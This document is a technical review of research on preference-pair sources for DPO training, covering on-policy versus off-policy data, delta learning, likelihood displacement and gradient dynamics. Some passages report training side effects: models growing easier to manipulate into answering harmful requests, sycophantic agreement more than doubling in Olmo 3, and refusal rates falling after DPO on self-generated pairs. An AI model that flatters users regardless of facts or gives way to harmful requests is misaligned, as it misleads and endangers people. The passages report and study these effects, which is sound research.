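The evidence on diversity is weaker. The researchers measured diversity as the difference between the log-probabilities a model gives to the chosen and rejected responses. This difference fluctuated widely during training on UltraFeedback and stayed near zero for Llama's pairs and Zephyr's own pairs. But a long response normally has a much lower log-probability than a short one, so two responses with the same content but different lengths would count as diverse.

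The two responses in an UltraFeedback pair may also differ more in quality. They usually come from models of different ability, whereas two ordinary samples from Llama are often about equally good. A wider gap could produce the result that the researchers attribute to diversity. The *InCo-DPO* experiment offers some support, since pairs from one strong outside model helped Mistral-Base. Each pair contrasted the best of several samples with the worst, which would have widened the gap. But that experiment used different models and training settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

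### Counting wins to choose a source

The researchers also propose a test that a developer can run before training. For each prompt, the developer takes two responses from the current model and two from the off-policy dataset. The labeller compares each on-policy response with each off-policy response, for four comparisons per prompt. If the on-policy responses win more than half of all comparisons, the developer should train on on-policy pairs, and otherwise on off-policy pairs. With 1,000 prompts, for example, 2,480 on-policy wins out of 4,000 comparisons give a score of 0.62.

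The test starts from an ideal distribution that gives a response a higher probability the more strongly the labeller prefers it. The better source of pairs is the one whose probabilities rank responses more like the ideal distribution does. Nobody can compute these probabilities for UltraFeedback, which mixes 17 models, so the researchers assume that each source always gives its own responses a higher probability than the other's. Under this assumption, the current model ranks two responses in the same order as the ideal distribution exactly when the labeller prefers its response, so the rate of agreement equals the current model's share of wins. The researchers could check the assumption only for the models in training, which gave their own responses the higher probability in 84% to 97% of comparisons.

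The researchers used 2,000 prompts and estimate that the test takes 3.2% as much compute as one pass through the full training set. They also ran it on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B.

| Model | On-policy share of wins before DPO | After an off-policy round | After an on-policy round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
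| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

A caption in the paper defines the score as the off-policy share of wins, but this must be a mistake. The algorithm recommends off-policy data when off-policy responses win more often, and the researchers treat scores below 0.5 as a reason to use off-policy data. These are consistent only if the score is the on-policy share of wins. The caption's definition would also mean that Phi-2 beat UltraFeedback's responses 77% of the time.

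The test picked the better source in 14 of the 15 cases, but this overstates the evidence. Nine of the cases involve the three weakest models, whose scores differed by at most 2.4 points between the two sources. Off-policy pairs did better in all nine, so the direction is probably right, but each result is weak. In the six cases with Llama and Zephyr, where the differences were larger, the test was right five times.

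The one wrong recommendation came after Zephyr's on-policy round. The score of 0.58 favoured on-policy pairs, but off-policy pairs added 8.52 points and on-policy pairs 5.46. The researchers attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's responses, which had a length-controlled win rate of 46% against UltraFeedback's, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. But that check appears to have compared Zephyr's responses only with UltraFeedback's chosen responses, whereas the test compares them with both responses in each pair. A model could win 58% of comparisons against both responses but only 46% against the chosen ones, so lower quality may not explain the failure.

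A worse failure happened with SLiC-HF, a loss that also trains on preference pairs but stops pushing the two responses apart once their log-probabilities differ by a set margin. After an off-policy round with this loss, Llama scored 28.88% and the test gave 0.66, again favouring on-policy pairs. Training on them reduced the score to 12.66%, a drop of 16.22 points. The paper reports a drop of 11.93 points because it measures from the score before any training. The researchers suspect that the difference between SLiC-HF and DPO caused the failure, since DPO gained 12.84 points in the same situation. However, two other on-policy rounds with SLiC-HF worked well. The test is based only on the responses and the labeller, so it cannot predict a problem with the loss.

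### Does a "stage" mean more than "the other model writes better answers"?

The test counts only whose responses the labeller prefers and does not measure diversity. The researchers acknowledge that the same model can be in both stages at once, depending on the off-policy dataset and the labeller. So a stage, as the test defines it, describes how a model's responses compare with one particular set of alternatives, rather than a phase the model passes through.

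An even simpler rule, using off-policy pairs when the model's AlpacaEval score is below a cutoff and on-policy pairs when it is above, works slightly better on the same 15 cases. It is right in all 15 for any cutoff between about 14% and 20%, although that range is known only in hindsight, and following the rule would also have led to the SLiC-HF collapse. Still, its fit to these cases means the results give little reason to prefer the two-stage account over the idea that a model should train on better responses than its own while they are available.

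The experiment with Llama's responses is the exception. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 24.59% on AlpacaEval and Zephyr 8.12%, so anyone using the test would almost certainly have chosen Llama's pairs over Zephyr's own, but the two sets helped Zephyr by about the same amount. The test would not have detected whatever made UltraFeedback so much more useful to Zephyr at that point, possibly its diversity or the quality gap within each pair.

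### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from a pair even if both responses are no better than what it already writes, as long as one is better than the other. Fine-tuning on the chosen response alone would then make the model worse or leave it unchanged, but preference training could still improve it beyond the level of the chosen response.

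The first test of this used a skill that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on responses with nine sections raised the average to 24.6. The training runs in the table used responses with two or three sections, fewer than the model already wrote.

| Training | Average number of bold sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
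| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, two responses with 3 sections each | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

SFT moved the model toward the three sections in its examples. DPO trained it to favor more sections, and it began turning nearly every word into a heading. This extreme case shows that DPO can push a model far past anything in its training data.

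A formula from Pan and colleagues shows why this is possible. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen responses and π_l the distribution of rejected ones, and suppose that the two responses in a pair are independent draws. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

Suppose half of the reference model's responses are good, the rejected responses come from the reference model, and 60% of the chosen responses are good. With β = 1, the formula gives a model whose responses are good 60% of the time, the same as the chosen ones. With β = 0.1, a more typical value, it gives 98%. Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to end up much better than its chosen responses, but their illustration uses β = 1. Training usually stops well before the minimum, so a real model would improve much less than the formula predicts.

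Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. When a student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's, the average update moves the student's weights along the difference between the two teachers' weights. If the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, the cosines between their weights and the correct weights are 0.59 and 0.31, so the difference still has a component of 0.28 in the right direction. The teachers' mistakes also add errors to the student's weights, but with many dimensions these are nearly at right angles to the student's own errors and do little damage if training stops in time. For a student that is already 80% accurate, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of such pairs of teachers to help.

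The practical test used Tulu-3-8B-SFT and the prompts from Ai2's Tulu 3 preference data. One small model wrote every chosen response, and the next-smaller model in its family wrote every rejected response. No judge labelled the pairs. The results are averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following.

| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
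|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 pairs | Many models, most of them larger | 63.0 |

Pairs from a 3B and a 1.5B model matched a dataset built with larger models, the largest having at least 70 billion parameters, and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgments. The smaller models' pairs relied on the assumption that the larger model's response is better, and GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels when it judged the pairs afterwards.

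Despite its lower average score, the Qwen 3B model was much better than Tulu-3-8B-SFT at competition mathematics (63.1 against 31.2 on MATH), so its responses were not weak there. The Llama pairs are cleaner evidence because Llama 3.2 3B scored slightly lower than Tulu-3-8B-SFT on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but training on its pairs raised Tulu's accuracy from 76.0 to 81.5. The rejected responses were also longer on average. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so some of the improvement may come from learning to avoid obviously broken text.

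One experiment varied the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses by training on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o rated each model's responses from 1 to 5. Performance improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses made little difference once it reached the level of the model in training. This helps explain why models don't always need better responses than their own to improve.

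DPO made the model worse when the training pairs preferred a 72B model's responses over those of a 32B or 14B model. Training reduced the probability of both responses, which Geng and colleagues suggest is harmful when both are much better than the model's own. Off-policy pairs from very strong models can therefore make a model worse if the two responses are too close in quality.

These results suggest another explanation for Zephyr's first round. Two random samples from one model, whether Zephyr or Llama, may differ too little to teach much, while UltraFeedback's responses differ clearly because they come from a mix of strong and weak models. This doesn't explain why Zephyr later learned so much from its own samples. A fairly easy way to check would be to measure the gaps in those three sets of pairs on a common scale, which no one has done.

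### Does the gap or the chosen response matter more?

Pan and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion with the same starting model. They built pairs from UltraFeedback that varied the quality of the chosen response and the gap separately, and measured both with the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. Better chosen responses raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed about the same. A wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

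In another of their experiments, imitation did almost as well as DPO. Continued SFT on the best response to each UltraFeedback prompt raised the win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%, while DPO that paired those responses with the worst available ones reached 36.5%. If the outside responses are much better than the model's own, most of the benefit may come from copying them. This supports the simpler explanation of why weak models gain from off-policy data.

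Yet the Qwen 3B pairs that Geng and colleagues used brought the same starting model to a win rate of 36.1%, although Qwen 3B scores only 17.8%. The two studies may be less contradictory than they look. Even the small gaps in Pan and colleagues' data could be past the point where Geng and colleagues saw the gains level off. Pan and colleagues' low-quality chosen responses could also be worse than what the starting model writes, and Geng and colleagues agree that quality matters in that range. The studies scored responses on different scales, so the published numbers can't be used to check either explanation. The studies also emphasise different outcomes, with Pan and colleagues basing their comparison on AlpacaEval, where the effects were largest, and Geng and colleagues averaging across many skills.

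### Delta learning in Olmo 3

Ai2 used delta learning to train its next family of open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that after extensive SFT, imitating more good examples no longer improves a model. Ai2 made such examples useful again by using them as the chosen responses in preference pairs, with much worse responses as the rejected ones.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the data used in the DPO stage of the 7B Olmo 3 model. In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. In another 125,000, a GPT model judged the responses, and the remaining 10,000 pairs were multi-turn conversations. The Qwen pairs are entirely off-policy, and their chosen responses come from a much larger model than the one being trained. Olmo 3 therefore shows that developers trust large gaps between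 chosen and rejected responses, but it doesn't test whether weak responses are enough.

A training problem can look like a problem with the preference pairs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its many subnetworks. At first, DPO on the pairs of Qwen responses from Ai2's Olmo 3 made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT. The same recipe had caused no such drop in an ordinary model. After the developers switched off the two mechanisms that spread work evenly across the subnetworks, DPO improved the quality of responses without harming reasoning.

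A model can also learn unintended habits from a large gap. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, training on the Qwen 3B pairs lowered the model's average score on six safety tests from 93.2 to 85.5, mainly because the model became easier to manipulate into answering harmful requests. Training on the original Tulu 3 pairs lowered it to 87.3, so the shared prompts may be partly responsible. But Qwen 3B is easier to manipulate than Qwen 1.5B, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the trained model picked up this difference along with the useful ones.

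Something similar may have happened in Olmo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with the user regardless of the facts, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the later reinforcement learning stage. Training on only the Qwen pairs led to more sycophantic agreement than training on only the GPT-judged pairs. Choosing the better response by model size alone involves no check on whether the larger model's habits are worth copying.

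## Why would the author of a response matter to DPO?

With unlimited pairs covering every possible response, DPO would produce the same model regardless of who wrote them. Real training uses only a few pairs per prompt and stops early, so the result also depends on how probable each response was under the initial model. Because a language model produces all its responses from one set of parameters, an update on one response also changes the others. These effects don't always make the model's own responses the better training data.

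### The ideal case

Take two responses to one prompt, and suppose labellers prefer the first with probability p. The model in training implies its own probability for that preference, q, which is σ of the input to the DPO loss. Averaged over many labels, the loss on this pair is

−p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

and it is lowest when q = p. A dataset that contains the pair ten times as often gives this term ten times the weight, but the lowest point stays at q = p. If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, one policy reaches the lowest point on every pair at once, namely the ideal policy from DPO's derivation. Pairs never have to compete, so it makes no difference which responses appear often and which models wrote them.

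The argument holds only if labels depend on the text alone. In the formula by Pan and colleagues, a response counts as chosen or rejected according to the distribution it came from, so changing the source of the responses changes the preferences and therefore the optimum.

The comparisons must also link every pair of responses, either directly or through a chain of other comparisons. If the data compares A only with B and C only with D, the loss doesn't determine how much probability A and B should have relative to C and D.

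A third condition, that every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, almost always fails. Under that condition, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that β moves DPO's optimum between the reference model and the single best response. But many public datasets have one pair and one label per prompt, so the observed probability is exactly 1. A wider margin then always lowers the loss, and the policies that minimise it no longer depend on the reference model. Hu and colleagues attribute the reference model's continuing influence to constraints outside the loss, such as early stopping. Developers therefore get a policy from partway through the optimisation, and the starting probabilities help determine which one.

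### One pair and four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, which the model writes 55%, 43%, 1% and 1% of the time. B is better than A, and C is better than D. The model has one adjustable score per response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides each result by their sum. Let β be 1.

DPO raises the chosen response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and leaves the other two scores unchanged. The loss starts at 0.69 and reaches 0.105 when the ratio of the chosen response's weight to the rejected one's is nine times its starting value, with the chosen weight tripled and the rejected weight cut to a third. For the pair (B, A), this gives B a weight of 1.29 and A 0.18. C and D stay at 0.01 each, so the total is 1.49 and B's share is 86%.

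The table also includes two mixed pairs, on the assumption that C is better than A and B is better than D.

| Training pair | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 43% | 1% | 1% |
| B preferred to A | 12.3% | 86.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| C preferred to D | 54.3% | 42.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| C preferred to A | 28.1% | 65.8% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| B preferred to D | 29.7% | 69.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

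All four runs end with the same loss after the same number of steps, so a developer watching only the loss would see no difference between them. But training on (B, A) greatly changes the model's output, while a model trained on (C, D) still writes A or B about 97% of the time.

The pair (C, A) resembles the common practice of preferring an expert's answer to the model's own mistake. Training on it halves the mistake's frequency, but most of the freed probability goes to B, which isn't in the pair. The expert's answer, C, reaches only 4.6%.

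More training on (C, D) would eventually make C the most common response. For C to make up half of the output, the loss must fall to about 0.0001. That takes more than 900 times as many steps at the same learning rate, because DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows.

How rare is too rare depends on β. At a more typical β of 0.1, a loss of 0.105 requires a much larger change in the scores, enough to take C from 1% to over 99%. A response that started at one in a million would reach only about 6%. Whole responses of a few hundred tokens, including those a model writes itself, are far rarer than that, so the example applies more to types of response than to exact wordings.

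### What shared parameters change

In a real language model, no response has a score of its own. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out what one small training step then does to the pair. Let s_w be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and let s_l be the same for the rejected response. The changes are proportional to

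- chosen response: ‖s_w‖² − s_w · s_l
- rejected response: s_w · s_l − ‖s_l‖²

The first term in the first line raises the probability of the chosen response, as DPO intends. The second term works against this when the gradients point in similar directions, because lowering the rejected response's probability then also lowers the chosen one's. Suppose s_w has length 1, s_l has length 1.5, and the cosine between them is 0.8. The chosen response's log-probability then changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one's by 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. Both responses become less likely, yet the margin grows by 0.85 and the loss falls.

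Chen and colleagues find that the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses usually point in similar directions, so lowering the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the chosen one. DPO is prone to this problem because it gives the two responses equal weight, whatever their gradients. Chen and colleagues propose rescaling the two updates separately to avoid it.

Spillover also reaches responses outside the pair, which can help. When Geng and colleagues improved Tulu with pairs from much smaller models, the gain depended on what Tulu learned from other models' text carrying over to its own answers. In the four-response example, if C beats D because its arithmetic is right, training on that pair might also teach the model to prefer whichever of A and B has the right arithmetic. But if C beats D because of its author's style, the model may learn that style instead.

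When one model writes both responses in a pair, there are fewer irrelevant differences to learn. But because the responses share phrasing, lowering the probability of the rejected response has a stronger tendency to lower the probability of the chosen one too.

### Why chosen responses often become less likely

Some of the fall is mathematically unavoidable. *MaPPO* (2025) credits Rafailov and colleagues with observing that the average log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, taken over the reference model's own responses, is the negative of a KL divergence. It can't be positive, so the average log-probability of those responses must fall as soon as training changes how likely any of them are. In the example above, training on (B, A) changes the log-probability by −0.53 on average, weighted by how often the model originally wrote each response.

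The conclusion reported in *MaPPO*, that DPO inevitably lowers the chosen response's likelihood, is too strong. B is also the model's own response, and its probability doubled. The arithmetic covers the average over all the reference model's responses, but the chosen ones are selected from the better ones. Some decline is still to be expected with on-policy pairs, and it doesn't necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong. Off-policy pairs are not constrained this way, so both responses can become more likely.

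A different mechanism acts on rejected responses that were already unlikely under the model. At each position after the rejected response departs from the chosen one, DPO lowers the score of the token written there and raises the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. If the written token had a probability of 1% and the most likely token had 90%, nearly all of the upward push goes to the most likely token. If the written token had 70%, the total upward push is less than a third as large. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the result the squeezing effect, in which probability concentrates on the tokens that were already most likely, and more strongly when the rejected response was improbable to begin with.

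*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) links the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already handles correctly. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows it in Pythia-410M, a small model, trained on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. Both the chosen and rejected responses lost probability while confident outputs gained, and responses that were already unlikely fell the most.

This should affect off-policy rejected responses more because the model assigns them lower probabilities. In the mathematics experiment in *3D-Properties*, the 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model assigned a probability of about 70% to a typical token in its own answers, compared with roughly a third for a typical token in Qwen's answers.

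### What the 3D-properties experiments support

*3D-Properties* offers a theory of why on-policy pairs should work better, and contrasts it with the purely empirical comparison that Tang and colleagues published in 2024. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, a degradation into merely suppressing rejected responses, and a dispersion of probability to responses outside the data.

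The argument starts from the gradients of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses. The gradient for the rejected response is larger by a factor of π(chosen)/π(rejected). If the chosen response has a probability of 10% and the rejected one 0.1%, the factor is 100. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit and the chosen one's vanishes, so DPO stops training the model toward the chosen response. A rejected response from the model itself starts with a higher probability than one from another source, so its probability should take longer to approach zero.

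The researchers demonstrate this with a tiny network that has 4 prompts and 10 possible responses. They gave responses a starting probability of 12% to imitate on-policy data and 2% to imitate off-policy data. When the chosen and rejected responses both started at 12%, the probability of the best response peaked at about 60%, and little probability shifted to responses outside the data. With longer training, the chosen responses also became less likely. The network saw the same pairs for hundreds of passes, whereas language models usually see them once, and the researchers acknowledge that the network exaggerates the effect.

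A bigger weakness is that the exploding factor comes partly from measuring gradients with respect to probabilities, while training adjusts parameters. With respect to log-probabilities, DPO's gradients for the chosen and rejected responses are equal in size, as the formula from Chen and colleagues shows. *3D-Properties* itself reports in its appendix that the gradients for both responses have the same scale at the level of single tokens, though it suggests that instability could still arise over whole sequences.

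The researchers also measured likelihoods in the mathematics experiment, which used worked solutions and Qwen's answers as the off-policy responses. Every on-policy response came from the 33B model. The scores below are the percentages of answers that received full marks from GPT-4, and the last two columns show the change in average log-probability per token.

| Model | Chosen from | Rejected from | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math | Chosen, change | Rejected, change |
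|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33B | Before DPO | – | 25.7% | 79.5% | – | – |
| 33B | 33B model | 33B model | 29.9% | 80.2% | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| 33B | Solutions | 33B model | 29.2% | 72.2% | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| 33B | 33B model | Qwen | 28.2% | 74.8% | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| 33B | Solutions | Qwen | 28.6% | 80.2% | +0.057 | −0.078 |
| 13B | Before DPO | – | 6.0% | 46.3% | – | – |
| 13B | 33B model | 33B model | 7.9% | 52.8% | −0.050 | −0.059 |
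| 13B | Solutions | 33B model | 4.8% | 47.9% | +0.051 | −0.306 |
| 13B | 33B model | Qwen | 4.3% | 41.2% | +0.068 | −0.174 |
| 13B | Solutions | Qwen | 3.2% | 39.5% | +0.085 | −0.116 |

The chosen responses lost likelihood only when both responses came from the 33B model, and those pairs gave the best results. So a fall in chosen likelihood can't explain why the off-policy pairs did worse here. It also means the squeezing effect, if present, was too weak to lower the likelihood of the chosen responses in the off-policy pairs in a single pass over the data.

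The researchers point instead to the rejected responses, which fell most slowly in the best run for each model. This pattern does not hold among the other runs. For the 13B model, the run whose rejected responses fell fastest scored highest of the remaining three on both tests, and the run whose rejected responses fell slowest scored lowest. The researchers also tried to slow the fall directly by using a smaller β for the rejected response, but this raised the 33B model's scores by only 0.2 points on MATH and 1.0 on SuperCLUE-Math, both within sampling error.

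The scores also support on-policy pairs less strongly than the overall result suggests. On MATH, the 33B model, the only one that trained on its own responses, scored 1.3 points higher with fully on-policy pairs than with fully off-policy ones, but each score has a standard error of about a point. On SuperCLUE-Math, the two kinds of pairs tied. The 13B model shows much larger gaps, but it trained on the 33B model's responses because it couldn't produce enough good ones itself. The researchers treat those responses as on-policy because the two models had the same training data, yet the 13B model gave a typical token in them a probability of 40%, compared with the 33B model's 70%. If on-policy means written by the model being trained, the 13B model's best result came from off-policy pairs, written by a stronger model whose responses it gave a fairly high probability.

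### Where the lost probability goes

If the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment trained a model on a single prompt with single-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.96 to 0.27, but this did little harm because variants such as "yes" with a leading space took its place. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and sharply raised that of "Yes".

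Models represent words as vectors, and DPO moves the model along the difference between the vectors for the chosen and rejected words. If those words are "No" and "Never", which share most of their meaning, the subtraction removes the shared part, and what remains can point toward an unrelated or even opposite word.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES. Let S⁺ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen response, and S⁻ the sum for the rejected response:

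CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

The score has the same form as the drag minus the push in the formula from Chen and colleagues, but uses internal vectors instead of gradients. For subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, ranking by CHES gave exactly the same order in each model as ranking by how much likelihood the chosen responses lost, and training on pairs with low scores made the chosen responses more likely. The number of characters the two responses shared did not predict the loss. UltraFeedback is off-policy for all the models tested, so displacement isn't limited to self-generated pairs. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was also often longer than the chosen one, so length also plays a part.

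Self-generated pairs caused the most serious failure. Razin and colleagues tried to make two fairly safe chat models refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two responses per request, a judge marked refusals as better, and a reward model broke ties. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on unseen requests fell by similar amounts.

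Training on responses from a varied set of other models, with human labels, caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals. The original on-policy data also worked once Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to score lower. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. The problem came from pairs whose responses were too similar, which are common when a model that already behaves well generates both. Developers who sample from their own model can avoid the problem by discarding such pairs, though that means losing most of what they generated.

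### Does the gradient vanish on off-policy responses?

Zhang and colleagues make a stronger theoretical claim in *P²-DPO*, that DPO can't learn from strictly off-policy responses at all. DPO weights the update for each pair by σ(r̂_l − r̂_w), where r̂_w = β · log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) and r̂_l is the same expression for the rejected response. They argue that if the reference model gives the chosen response a probability near zero, the denominator makes r̂_w go to infinity, so the weight goes to zero and training ignores the pair.

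A low probability under the reference model does not make the ratio large at the start of training, because the model being trained starts as a copy of the reference model and gives the response the same low probability. A response with a log-probability of −400 under one also has −400 under the other, so the ratio is 1. Both r̂ terms are then zero, and every pair starts with the same weight, β · σ(0) = β/2. A developer who wants improbable responses to count for less therefore has to add such a weighting to the loss.

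The claim can hold only later in training, and only with a further assumption. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) make that assumption in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, the paper whose definition of on-policy Zhang and colleagues adopt. Yang and colleagues start correctly from a weight of 0.5β, then assume that the first updates raise r̂_w so much that the weight collapses, while the response remains too improbable for the model to generate.

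A pair can lose most of its weight after only a small change in what the model writes. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to a tenth of its starting value once the chosen response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by about 29. The worked solutions average a log-probability of −1.43 per token under the 33B Baichuan2 model, so a 300-token solution at that average has a total log-probability of about −429. If the whole lead of 29 came from making this solution more likely, the total would rise to −400, and a typical token's probability would rise from 24% to 26%.

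But the weight depends only on the lead, not on rarity, so an on-policy pair with the same lead has the same weight. The lead grows faster when the model can easily tell the two responses apart. In the *3D-Properties* runs with the 33B model, the average lead per token grew by about 0.001 with on-policy pairs and by 0.13 to 0.32 with the other three kinds. For 300-token answers, the three larger values would cut the weight to a few percent of its starting value or less. The largest lead came from pairs whose chosen response was the model's own and whose rejected response was Qwen's, so a large lead doesn't require an improbable chosen response. The off-policy solutions also became more likely, which a vanishing gradient would have prevented.

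Zhang et al. and Yang et al. also argue that the KL penalty prevents a model from learning any response to which the reference model gives zero probability, because the KL divergence would be infinite. This is true at exactly zero, but a softmax never outputs exactly zero, and the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the response's rarity. Under the ideal policy with β = 0.1, a response with a reference probability of one in a million reaches about 2% if its reward is one point higher than the others', and over 99% if it is two points higher. DPO also doesn't compute the KL divergence during training. Hu et al. show that with one label per prompt, the optimum doesn't depend on the reference model.

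The practical advice in the two papers doesn't depend on the theory. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4V correct a vision-language model's mistakes with minimal changes, then ran supervised fine-tuning on the corrected and reference answers before starting DPO, so that the chosen responses were no longer improbable. With LLaVA-1.5-13B and 4,800 examples, this gave much better results on hallucination tests than DPO alone. But fine-tuning on correct answers could reduce hallucinations by itself, so the gain doesn't show that DPO alone couldn't learn from those answers.

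## When does theory say self-sampling should help?

A model should gain most from its own samples when it rarely writes the best responses at the start of training, and gain little when it already writes them often. Two theoretical accounts support this prediction. One, from 2024, examines how training objectives move probability between responses. The other, from 2026, examines how much can be learned about the ideal policy from a model's samples, and also implies that another model's responses can be better training data than the model's own.

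### Fresh samples and the negative gradient

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separates two properties of a training method. The first is on-policy sampling, which, as in reinforcement learning, means drawing fresh responses from the current model. The second is a negative gradient, the part of an update that lowers the probability of a bad response. DPO on a fixed dataset has a negative gradient but no on-policy sampling. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) can have on-policy sampling without a negative gradient, since it fine-tunes a model on its own samples and gives more weight to those with higher rewards. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, has both.

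Tajwar and colleagues expected the value of on-policy sampling to depend on where the reward peaks. They first tested this on a toy problem in which the prompt is one token, the response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the reward is the average of the ten tokens' rewards. The reference model most often writes tokens around number 15. One reward function peaks at token 20, which the reference model writes almost as often, and the other peaks at token 70, which is about nine times rarer. Drawing new samples more often sped up learning in both cases, but drawing them less often did much less harm when the peak was at token 20.

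The next tests used the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and rewards that depended only on response length, so the true reward was known exactly. In the Min Length task, shorter responses are better, but the reference model rarely writes very short ones. In Mode Length, the best length is the dataset's average, which the reference model already tends to produce. Skew Length also rewards short responses, but Tajwar and colleagues cut 95% of the dataset's responses short, so most of the data differs from the reference model's output.

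| Method | On-policy sampling | Negative gradient | Toy problem, peak at token 70 (reward, maximum 1) | Min Length (final length) | Skew Length (final length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | No | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| RWR | Yes | No | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |

The toy problem used IPO, a variant of DPO that trains toward a fixed margin between the two responses instead of an ever-wider one. The length tasks, where lower numbers are better, used DPO.

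In Mode Length, all the methods did about equally well, and the runs that sampled most often were sometimes less stable. In Min Length, offline and on-policy DPO ended at the same length, but on-policy DPO took 0.4 hours to get there and offline DPO took 1.3. Skew Length is the only length task in which offline DPO ended up worse, and its reported uncertainty of 14.0 is larger than the gap. For DPO, these length tasks are therefore better evidence that fresh samples speed up learning than that they improve the final model.

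The on-policy methods also learned from fresh samples that Tajwar and colleagues scored with a reward model trained on the preference data, while offline DPO learned only from the original labels. On-policy training could therefore use whatever the reward model had learned about responses outside the dataset. But reward models are unreliable on responses unlike those in their training data. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling in practice needs preference data with broader coverage than the reference model provides.

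Their full-scale tests don't include on-policy DPO. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, they varied how often RWR and REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, drew new samples. More frequent sampling gave higher rewards. On UltraFeedback they compared only offline methods, and DPO improved Mistral-7B much more than fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Pan and colleagues found almost no difference between DPO and this kind of fine-tuning when they used the best response to each prompt, so the value of the negative gradient may depend on how good the preferred responses are.

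In many of these tests, the "off-policy" samples are also only slightly out of date. In the Min Length experiment with PPO, the model drew up to 256 samples at a time and used 64 per update, so the oldest samples were only three updates old. The experiments by Tajwar and colleagues support the claim that fresh samples can work better than stale samples or a fixed dataset when good responses are rare. That is narrower than the finding Zhang, Basirat and Elliott cite them to support, that a model's own pairs work better than another model's.

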